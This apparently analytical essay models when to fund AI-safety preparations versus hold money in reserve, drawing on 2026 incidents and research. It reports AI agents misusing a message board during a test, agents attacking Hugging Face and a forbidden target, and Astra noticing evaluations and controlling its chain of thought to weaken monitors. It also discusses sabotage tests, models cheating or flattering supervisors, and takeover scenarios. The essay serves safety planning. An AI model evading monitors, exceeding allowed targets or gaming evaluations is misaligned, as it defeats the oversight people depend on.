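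Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a problem. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. People could monitor the safety window in a similar way by agreeing beforehand on a short list of indicators, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do without help. Each indicator needs a threshold and a source that someone checks regularly.

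People agree faster on what a warning sign means when those who want to continue bear the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's new rule, a likely violation of a critical security boundary immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, the on-call staff knew that the agents were misusing the message board but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would probably have had to stop it.

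The decision to declare that the window has opened goes faster if everyone knows who can make it. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. A funder or a group of organisations could likewise name one person who may declare the window open, and a deputy for when that person is away. Otherwise they may spend the first weeks of the window arguing over whether to declare it open and who gets to decide.

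That person also needs standing authority to move certain staff and spend a certain amount without further approval. A declaration that only starts the usual grant process shortens the recognition lag but not the mobilization lag. Promises to take particular actions when an indicator reaches its level go further and raise other problems.

Drills help with the later steps. In one kind, an organisation spends a day or a week acting as though a particular event had happened, such as a rival announcing a system far beyond anything known, to be demonstrated the following week. In another, a team tries to meet its goals for the next two months in a week. Both show which contracts, passwords and people are missing, while there is still time to get them.

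In the invented case, cutting the lag by a month is worth three units in the three-month and 12-month windows and nothing in the 36-month one. Money for drills and monitoring would come out of other preparation, which keeps 40 percent of its value, so in either of the shorter windows the funder could give up as much as 7.5 units of other preparation to cut the lag by a month. Reducing lag is therefore a fairly safe purchase for a funder who can't tell whether the window will last three months or 12.

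### The cost of false alarms

Measures that make people react sooner also make them react to more false alarms. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A false declaration that the window has opened would do more harm. Staff would drop useful projects, they might use up part of the reserve, and people would be slower to believe the next declaration.

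Suppose that a group can declare now or wait a month for conclusive evidence. If the window really has opened, declaring now saves a month of lag, which is worth three units in the shorter windows of the invented case. If it hasn't, the false alarm costs c units. Declaring now is the better bet when the probability p that the window has opened is high enough:

p > c / (c + 3)

If a false alarm does one unit of harm, the group should declare when it is more than 25 percent sure, but if a false alarm does nine units of harm, the group should wait until it is at least 75 percent sure.

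This suggests having several levels of alarm. Steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as calling a meeting, checking the indicators daily or asking staff to postpone leave, can start at a low probability. Moving most of the staff or spending most of the reserve should require a much higher one. OpenAI did something similar with the model Astra. It required extra monitoring as soon as it suspected that Astra might be critical, and kept testing for more than three weeks before deciding whether it was.

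The loss of trust is harder to put into a formula. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise. Tightening the criteria alone would give reviewers more false alarms to investigate, and they were already struggling to keep up in the spring.

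### Signs that the estimate is wrong

A drill that overruns is the clearest sign that a plan underestimates the lag. If the plan allows two weeks to move staff and the drill takes five, the planner should add at least three weeks to the lag. Even a drill that finishes on time gives only a lower limit on the lag, because people know it is a drill. They don't have to argue about whether the event is real or abandon a product that customers are waiting for.

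Overestimating the lag as a precaution also loses value. In the two shorter windows of the invented case, a funder who underestimates the lag by one month holds back five units more than people can absorb, and loses two units of value compared with the best split. A funder who overestimates it by one month holds back too little and loses three.

A missing agreement to act on an indicator is harder to notice than a late drill. An organisation can have a good dashboard and still fail to act on it, as happened at OpenAI in June, when the alert worked but the test continued. One way to check for this is to ask several decision-makers separately what they would do if a given indicator reached its threshold tomorrow. If their answers differ, the estimate has left out the time they will need to agree. Without rules on when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and report it to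 the government, an estimate of the recognition lag is mostly a guess about how long people will argue. Casar asked Anthropic for its rules on this and complained that its reply did not fully answer.

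## Sorting preparations by how long they take to build

Naming the person who may declare the window open takes a day. Passing a law or building a secure data centre can take years, so people may have to start before they have any idea when the window will open. A preparation can wait for a reliable warning if its build time, from decision to readiness, is shorter than the time left after that warning, which is the warning time plus the usable window.

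If a preparation takes longer to build than the safety window lasts, people must start before any warning to finish in time. If it takes less time, they can wait, and they will know more about what they need when they start. Sometimes only the early stages are slow, so people can complete those in advance and leave the rest until there is a warning.

In the invented case, the lags leave ten usable months in a 12-month window. Suppose a reliable warning arrives three months before the window opens. Anyone who waits for the warning before starting has 13 months, so an 18-month project would finish five months too late.

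Starting today may not be enough either. If the window opens in two years and lasts 12 months, a project that takes more than 36 months will miss it whatever anyone does. The projects to start now are the ones that take between 13 and 36 months. For other windows, with the same invented lags, warning and opening date, the limits are:

| Window (months) | Can wait for the warning if it takes up to | Can still finish if started today and it takes up to |
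|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 36 months |
| 36 | 37 months | 60 months |

A longer window lets people postpone more of the quick projects, as the common view predicts, but it also gives slow projects time to finish. A four-year training programme would finish too late to help if the window lasts 12 months, but is worth starting today if it lasts 36. The range of build times that require an immediate start is 23 months wide in every row, so a longer window moves the range without shrinking it.

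These limits are generous, because a project that finishes on the last day of the window does no good. If people need six months to benefit from a finished project, every limit falls by six months, and with a three-month window, every project would have to start before the warning.

### How long laws take

Recent state laws on AI have the best-documented build times. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

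February 3, 2026 is a better starting point for timing SB 315 than January 2025, when the bill's official history begins. On that day in February, a senator introduced an earlier bill with the same title, listed in BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026). SB 315 itself started as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, as Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* records, and senators replaced its whole text before passing it in May 2026. Counting from February 3, the law took five months to reach the governor's signature and will take 11 to come into force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on January 1, 2028, which is 23 months after the earlier bill was introduced. This count leaves out the time people spent drafting that bill.

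New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to write safety and security protocols, took about as long. A legislator introduced it on March 5, 2025 (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The legislature passed it in June, but the governor had until the end of the year to act and signed it only in December, with significant changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the reported effective date as January 1, 2027, almost 22 months after the bill's introduction.

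Much of this time comes after the politicians have agreed. In Illinois, 18 of the 23 months lie between the signature and the first audits. Legislators set that interval and could shorten it in an emergency. California's law on advanced AI took effect three months after its governor signed it (Alston & Bird, 2026). If a law requires audits, though, companies would still need time to find auditors and prepare for them.

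Legislators can also move much faster in a crisis if somebody has already written the text. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives the example of the 2008 US bank rescue, which Congress passed within days, largely based on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The slow early stages in such cases are writing the proposal and earning the trust of the people who will draft the law. Advocates can do both in advance and wait to seek a vote, which costs far less than a full campaign.

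These examples, though, omit the proposals that nobody picked up. The cyberattack law passed more than a year after the hack. gabsherm also points out that the successful proposals came from people inside government, so they are weak evidence that outside advocates could do the same. Outsiders would depend on relationships with legislators' staff, which gabsherm says groups build over years.

### Facilities, staff and tools

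Build times for most other preparations are much less certain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that research programmes take years to mature, that developing a supply of skilled people takes sustained effort, and that computing infrastructure takes a long time to procure and build. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which human researchers then checked and revised. These claims are plausible, but the researchers give no measured times for any of them, so a planner can't tell whether "years" means two or six.

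Security may be among the slowest preparations to build. The highest level on RAND's security scale for AI companies, SL5, is meant to stop even the most capable state attackers. People who plan for very short timelines often doubt that a company could reach it within two or three years. Some of the necessary work may not seem urgent today, but it will be ready in time only if a company starts well before it does.

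Staffing takes less time when suitable people already exist. Most of the Anthropic teams reassigned to security work finished within two or three months, but a person who has to learn a new field first will take much longer. Tools also take less time when a company can extend what it already has. OpenAI took less than six weeks to extend its existing monitoring after tracing the Hugging Face attack. A company with no monitoring would first have to collect examples of bad behaviour and adjust its alerts until they caught real problems without too many false alarms.

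The table applies the test to a 12-month window in the invented case, with 13 months left after the warning:

| Preparation | Build time | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring audits | 23 months | Dates of the Illinois bills | Start before the warning |
| Law requiring safety protocols | 22 months | Dates of the New York bill | Start before the warning |
| Highly secure data centre | Probably years | General statements | Start before the warning |
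| Newly trained specialists | Probably years | General statements | Start before the warning |
| Relationships with legislators' staff | Years | One writer's account | Start before the warning |
| Evaluation and monitoring tools | Under six weeks to extend, longer to create | OpenAI's response in 2026 | Create the basic tools now and extend them later |
| Computing contract | Perhaps weeks if the chips are running, years if someone must build the data centre | Guess for the contract, general statements for construction | Wait only if there will be spare capacity |
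| Research agenda | Perhaps weeks to write, years to carry out | Guess for the writing, general statements for the research | Start the slow studies now |
| Written emergency plan | Perhaps weeks | Guess | Can wait, judging by build time alone |

With a 36-month window, work on both laws could wait for the warning, because people would then have 37 months. For the entries listed as "years", the answer depends on how many years. A data centre that takes two years could also wait, but one that takes four would need to be started now. With a 12-month window, the four-year data centre would be too late even if work began today. Before funding one of these projects, a funder should ask builders or recruiters for a real estimate, since a difference of a year or two can change whether the project can wait.

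### When the opportunity closes before the window does

Emergency plans are quick to write, but build time alone seems a poor guide to when to write them, because the conditions for writing them well may end before the safety window opens. People usually recommend such plans among the first preparations, and a 2025 post on the AI Futures blog explains why companies should write them early. The leading company might have only weeks to decide whether to hand its computing power to an AI researcher that may be misaligned. By then, security rules may keep outside experts away, and executives may have no time to consult Congress or the public. Companies also don't yet know which rules will favour them, so they will probably write fairer ones now than they would later.

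In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the more general question of which problems raised by very advanced AI people can leave for superintelligence to solve. A sceptic might say all of them except alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems would no longer matter, while an aligned one could solve them better than anyone could today.

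MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, because the early work only helps until the AI arrives. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they want a few people to become experts in it.

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. People could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. They would then control the superintelligence that came afterwards, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also disrupt public debate before it is good enough to help govern that disruption.

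Other problems can be dealt with well before they arise. Countries are now setting rules on autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Superintelligence might not much shorten the time needed for treaties and training, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years. Some bargains, including international ones, are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

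When the opportunity to make a preparation closes before the safety window ends, a planner should use that earlier date as the deadline. Even an agreement that takes only a month to write has to be made before the warning if nobody would sign it once the warning comes. A longer safety window doesn't help unless it also keeps the opportunity open.

Critics object that this approach assumes alignment will succeed. They think misaligned AI will most likely take over, so preparing for what comes after alignment is mostly wasted effort. One reply is that even someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90 percent should give the later problems some weight, though only a ninth as much as someone who puts it at 10 percent. The critics answer that people can avoid takeover only by not building superintelligence, and that most of the later problems would then never come up.

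The objection is strong against preparations for a world that already has aligned superintelligence, such as rules for settling other solar systems. It is much weaker against preparations for a human seizure of power, which could happen before superintelligence exists. It also counts against waiting, because leaving a problem for aligned AI to solve works only if aligned AI arrives.

### What to put first

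Researchers who expect most alignment work to happen in the last few years before very advanced AI have reason to prioritize getting close enough to the leading models to study them, and well enough placed for companies to use their results. They can also learn relevant fields in advance, practise experimenting with capable models and adopting new AI tools quickly, and find out how much rest they need to do their best work. Most of this takes months or years and can't be bought once the window opens.

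A company that expects AI to replace its top researchers by 2027, and will accept no more than three months' delay, needs a shorter list of preparations. One plan for such a company starts with keeping its models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what drives their actions, so that people and other AI systems can monitor it. The company then needs good monitors, tests for dangerous behaviour, better security, and controls that would work even if a model were secretly acting against it. Research into how models work internally has lower priority because it may not produce dependable results in time.

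Readable reasoning needs almost no building, because leading models already do much of their reasoning in words. But a company that trains its models to reason in a more efficient, unreadable form may find it hard to go back. Sorting preparations by build time alone would therefore give the wrong answer here too.

The AI Futures blog instead gives first priority to companies coordinating with each other and with governments to stop the race to superintelligence. If that fails, it recommends that companies invest in planning and transparency. They should decide in advance what evidence of alignment they would need before giving a model great power, and give influence over that decision to someone whose incentive is to reduce risk. They should also keep governments informed as capabilities rise, so that officials have time to build expertise before a company needs their help.

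Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about time, since a researcher with five years can learn a new field, while a company with two has to work with the techniques it has. The harder disagreement is about governments. The company assumes in its list that they won't act in time, and it ranks openness about its safety reasoning below technical measures. The Illinois and New York dates give that assumption some support. But the bank rescue shows that a government with a text ready can act in days, and officials can't acquire years of expertise in that time. The test therefore favours informing them early, even for a company that doubts they will act.

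A law that is ready in time can still lose its force when people need it. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI helps companies comply with its 2024 AI Act, and enforcement was due to start in August 2026. The AI Futures blog predicts that the threat of fines will weaken as companies keep their best models for internal research and care less about selling in Europe. But a company that followed the code would still have its safety team, its analysis of possible disasters and its contacts with outside evaluators. It would also have written records of its security measures, which the US government could request in an emergency without waiting for the company to compile them.

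## Estimating how fast prepared work goes out of date

Even if people finish a preparation in time, it may no longer suit the AI systems they then face. In the invented case, preparation is assumed to keep 40 percent of its value. For a real project, the share it keeps, q, could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all. q matters most when the window is short, because most of the budget then goes to preparation.

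### Ord's case for doing some work later

The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this question in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. His reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another risk mattered more, that work on policy would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

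Ord weighs four considerations against this. A change of course does more good the earlier it happens, so people shouldn't put off working out where to direct their effort. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or gaining political influence, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth compounds, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has serial depth, meaning its stages must be done in order. He is least certain about this last consideration, because examples from business suggest starting at most a couple of years ahead.

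He concluded that people should build general-purpose resources first and leave most research on specific risks for later. He found it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. But he allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a risk is credible, and it can make a field respectable enough to attract other scientists. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested another exception to him after the essay was written. Some early research is a hedge in case the danger comes sooner than expected, because few people will have worked on it by then and each extra piece of work will count for more.

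Ord was considering a wait of 25 to 35 years. In the survey he used, the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave an even chance by 2050. A funder who expects the safety window to open in 16 months should be able to see the problem much more clearly.

### Turning age into retained value

A simple way to put a number on ageing is a half-life, h, the time in which a preparation loses half of its remaining value. An item that is *a* months old when people need it then keeps

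q = 2^(−a/h)

A half-life of 12 months and a lead of 16 months give 0.397, or roughly the 40 percent of the invented case. With the same lead, other half-lives change what the budget achieves:

| Half-life (months) | Value retained after 16 months | Total value, three-month window | Total value, 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.7% | 20 | 58 |
| 12 | 39.7% | 43 | 70 |
| 36 | 73.5% | 75 | 87 |

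The best reserve is the same in every row, but raising the half-life from six months to 36 adds 55 units of value in the three-month window and 29 in the 12-month window. It adds nothing in the 36-month window, where the whole budget is in reserve.

The formula also shows how much Ord's guess depends on his long wait. An item loses nine tenths of its value in about 3.3 half-lives. Losing that much over 25 to 35 years implies a half-life of at most 7.5 to 10.5 years, while losing it over 16 months implies a half-life of less than five months. Applying his guess to work done 16 months ahead therefore assumes that the work goes out of date roughly 20 times as fast.

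A single item rarely loses its value this smoothly. A test may work well for a year and then become useless within a month. The formula better describes the average over many items that all have the same chance of failing each month. The half-life is then the age at which half of them have failed, and a half-life of 12 months corresponds to a 5.6 percent chance of failing each month.

Half-lives measured today probably overstate how long prepared work will stay useful during the window. Much of this work goes out of date because AI systems change, so it will age faster if AI research speeds up. If the pace of AI progress tripled when the window opened, a 12-month half-life would shrink to four months. Work that had kept 40 percent of its value until then would be down to 20 percent four months later. If the window is short because progress is fast, its shortness does little to limit this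 loss.

### The shelf life of evaluations

Evaluations test what AI systems can do or tend to do. How long they stay useful is fairly easy to measure, because organisations usually announce when they publish a test and sometimes announce when they stop using it. Many tests stop being useful because of saturation, when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

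The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, were almost all solved within about 14 months of its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 percent. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that the best score had reached 98 percent by September 2026.

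Forecasters had expected the test to last longer. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave only a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more, and thought a score between 60 and 70 percent was most likely.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, lasted 18 months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and gave up on it in February 2026, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to the Chinese edition of the post, *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026). That is about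 16 percent of the whole set, so much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score came from faults in the test. Some models had also seen problems and solutions in training. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete have also reached a limit. In May 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an AI agent, because recent models had saturated them. It also reported that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was approaching its ceiling after little more than a year.

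We have well-dated useful lives for only two public capability tests, 14 and 18 months, so a half-life of about 16 months seems a reasonable guess for such tests. A test made 16 months ahead would then keep half its value on average, slightly more than in the invented case. This guess may be too short, because people hear more about tests that stop working than about obscure ones that still work, or too long if progress speeds up during the window.

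Saturated tests can keep some of their value. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, to check that newer models still resist them. An old test can also be the starting point for a new one. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and added a second target that was off-limits to the models. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, while the later model Astra never did. OpenAI published these results 45 days after tracing the attack. People preparing tests may therefore do well to build the slow, general part early and add the specific trap once they know what to look for.

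Some changes in AI systems can weaken many tests at once. For example, a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In its contribution to the system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A funder who pays for ten different behavioural tests is less well protected than if the tests were independent, because one change in the models can devalue all ten.

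### The shelf life of safety techniques

Some techniques last much longer than tests. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human comparisons of their behaviour, and OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT five years later. If the method still had more than half its value then, its half-life was longer than five years.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, has gone out of date faster. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it might be fragile.

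In March 2026 the method still looked sound. For *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI told 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No model complied more than 15.4 percent of the time, and a model that can't make these changes probably can't disguise its intentions either. More reinforcement learning also seemed to help, cutting one small model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

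By September, neither result held for Astra. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent on reasoning of about the same length. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, a change OpenAI had not seen in previous models. In one example, researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

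Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning, so monitors often lacked the evidence they needed. But the technique still had some value. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems in a test, a specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. In OpenAI's other tests, however, monitors with the same access generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

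About 14 months passed between Korbak and colleagues' warning and this decline. The half-life of the technique's value depends on how much of that value one thinks is left. If half is left, the half-life is about 14 months, and if three quarters is left, it is about 34 months. These figures are rough because OpenAI's tests measure how often monitors catch particular behaviour, not how valuable the whole technique is.

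Later work makes the longer figure look optimistic. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better text prediction and some architectural changes to better performance without written reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

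### Three reasons for losing value

Prepared work can lose value for several reasons, and upkeep helps with only some of them. The AI systems may have changed, somebody else may have solved the problem, or the work may have been wrong from the start. A half-life counts all of these as ageing. Ord's reasons for his guess of a tenth include the second and third. He adds that later tools may make the same work easier, so early work can look like a poor use of money even if nothing is wrong with it.

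These losses can be combined in one estimate:

q = r × s × 2^(−a/h)

Here r is the chance that the work was originally right, and s is the chance that nobody else has made it unnecessary. Suppose both are 0.8 and the half-life is 24 months. After 16 months, q is again about 0.40. If the funder starts eight months later, q rises to 0.51, whereas it would rise to 0.63 if the whole loss came from ageing with a 12-month half-life. Perfect upkeep couldn't raise q above 0.64, because it doesn't correct a mistaken idea or stop other people from solving the problem first.

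Changes in AI systems are the easiest cause to address through design or maintenance. A monitor that reads actions as well as reasoning can still use the actions when the reasoning becomes less informative. Retraining may also restore some of a technique's lost effectiveness. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to compress its reasoning and another trained to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three. This is encouraging, but these were test models, and it is unclear whether the method would work as well on a model like Astra.

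Developers could also avoid the changes that make old safety work useless. Some safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, an architecture that lets a model do more processing without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI further in that direction. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard would keep every monitor that depends on readable reasoning useful for longer. But it might not have prevented Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which OpenAI is quite confident did not come from changes in architecture.

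Good design and upkeep don't help much when somebody else solves the problem first. In 2026, OpenAI extended its own monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, inside and outside the company. An outside group that had spent the previous year building a similar monitor for OpenAI would have had little left to offer. A funder can reduce this risk by asking companies what they already plan to build and funding something else. This loss is also less serious than the others, because the problem still gets solved, even if not with the funder's money.

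Work that was wrong from the start needs checking, and updating it wastes more effort. SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests when it was released, even though OpenAI had tried to remove them. OpenAI found many of the remaining faults only 18 months later, after progress on the benchmark had slowed. Paying an independent group to look for faults in the first month would probably have been a better use of money than adding new problems every year.

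### Practice runs on weak models

Some researchers think experiments on today's models are worth running even though most of the results will go out of date. They expect the decisive work to happen after a company trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe and before it starts using that model internally. Safety researchers' time will be extremely scarce in that period, and by one guess, each day of delay could cost the company a billion dollars in revenue. It may therefore make sense to spend months on experiments now to save a few days or even hours then.

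On this view, present experiments are practice runs. They give a rough idea of which technique to try first, though the exact numbers mean little. They also produce reusable software and show who is good at what. Someone may be excellent at attacking safety measures but only average at studying how models work inside, and it helps to learn this before time is short.

The parts of such a project age at different rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project starts with six units of value in its results, two in its software and two in the people it trains. Their half-lives are six, 24 and 60 months, respectively. After 16 months, the results are worth 0.9 units, the software 1.3 and the people 1.7. The project has kept 39 percent of its value, and three quarters of that is in the software and the people.

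Critics reply that the results can do more harm than good. Researchers may become confident in a wrong conclusion, then waste time on the wrong technique or miss a fatal problem. A perfectly rational reader would give a weak experiment little weight and so would never be worse off for seeing it. In the example, a misleading result that wasted three units of work would cancel everything the software and the people contributed.

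Defenders of practice runs concede that this is a real danger, especially for junior researchers, but think experienced researchers know to take only qualitative lessons from such work. Critics doubt this, because researchers often aren't measuring what they think they are. Switching to theory doesn't avoid the problem, since theoretical work is even further from the systems that will matter.

OpenAI's tests of control over reasoning give the critics some support. The qualitative lesson in March was that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, and six months later Astra showed the opposite. But OpenAI had warned in March that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and had promised to keep reporting the measure for new models. The result went out of date, but the test still worked well enough to detect the change.

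## Estimating what AI labour can do inside the window

In the invented example, people can turn only five units of money a month into useful work, so a funder who expects a short window has little use for a reserve. That limit assumes that humans do the research. If AI systems did most of it, more work might get done in a month inside the window than in a year before it. This depends more on how much of the work AI systems can't speed up than on how fast they are.

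### From AI labour to calendar time

One optimistic estimate assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that people can trust even with work that is hard to check. Together they do 3 million years of human labour per calendar year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. If the company assigns 20 percent of them to alignment, they would do about as much alignment work in two months as 10,000 people would in eight years.

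The arithmetic is right. At 50 times human speed, 60,000 copies do 3 million years of labour in a year, and 20 percent of them is 12,000. Two months at that speed is 100 months of work, or just over eight years. But the inputs are guesses with very wide error bars, and the company may not give alignment 20 percent. If it assigned only one researcher in a thousand, as Cotra fears, 60 copies would work on alignment instead of 12,000.

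Even with all 12,000, the estimate counts how much thinking gets done, not how quickly projects finish. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster still has to wait for a model to train. If AI speeds up a share f of the work s times and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of it 50 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8 and the other ten don't change, so the job takes 11.8 days and is done about 8.5 times as fast. If AI speeds up only half the job, it takes 51 days, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring that below 50 days.

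In the invented case, a faster job means that people can absorb more money each month:

| Share of work that AI does 50 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job | Units absorbed per month | Total value, three-month window | Total value, 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 43 | 70 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 | 46 | 99 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 42 | 65 | 100 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 168 | 100 | 100 |

With a 12-month window, doubling the pace of work is enough for people to use nearly the whole budget, so it hardly matters to the funder whether AI can do 50 percent of the work or 99 percent. With a three-month window, the funder should hold 10 units in reserve if AI can do 50 percent of the work, and the entire budget if it can do 99 percent. The common view that short windows favour preparation therefore depends on some of the work staying slow.

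To fit a year's work into one month, AI has to speed up about 94 percent of it by a factor of 50. If it speeds up 90 percent, the two months in the optimistic estimate are equivalent to about 17 months of ordinary progress, not eight years. If it speeds up half, they are equivalent to about four. The estimate comes with the caveat that a severe shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the few things that would make it wrong, though purely theoretical work could go on for a very long time without experiments.

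The formula may slightly underestimate what AI labour can do, because researchers with plenty of it might work differently, spending the equivalent of a month choosing one experiment instead of running ten. But 12,000 copies are only as useful as 12,000 people if someone can divide the problem into that many parts. Many research problems have steps that must be done in order, and extra copies don't help with those.

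Delay also matters more when AI labour is fast. In the three-month window, cutting the lag by a month adds three units when people absorb five units a month, but about 25 when they absorb 42. The table also assumes that the AI systems are ready as soon as the lags end. If the systems become good enough only halfway through the single usable month, the total in the 90 percent row falls from 65 to 54.

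### The case for automating alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable, and in the other, safe access to better AI speeds up safety work. If the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour, he expects disaster, unless safety turns out to need little work or people hold capability back. He doubts anyone will hold it back for long, so he wants AI to do much of the safety work.

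His goal is AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one, and he thinks it is probably much easier. He thinks that asking how humans could align a superintelligence was the wrong question, because humans need only get far enough for AI to help with the rest. They can keep supervising the AI while it helps.

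Using AI labour for safety would be easiest in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems do a great deal of high-quality safety work but can't cause a catastrophe. The sweet spot may be shorter than the safety window. It begins when the systems become useful enough, which may happen well after the window opens, and ends when people can no longer contain them. Better containment and better methods for getting useful work out of weaker systems would both make it last longer.

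He expects such a period because AI capable of escaping human control could probably also do expert alignment research. The harder question is whether people can get that research out of it safely. His main concern is judging the results. An AI system may cheat on a test, flatter its supervisor's existing views, or produce something so unfamiliar that nobody knows how to evaluate it.

How serious this is depends on the kind of research. When the goal is to raise a score, such as how often a model resists a jailbreak, progress is easy to see. In most experimental alignment research, as in biology or physics, people have to interpret results but can test an interpretation with another experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to expect or whether an untested plan makes sense, because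 people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, which philosophers and political thinkers have long done without settling much.

In a short window, AI could produce conceptual research faster than other kinds of research because it needs no experiments, but people would have the most trouble knowing whether to believe it. If each of the 12,000 copies wrote one paper for every human-year of work, together they would write 50,000 papers a month.

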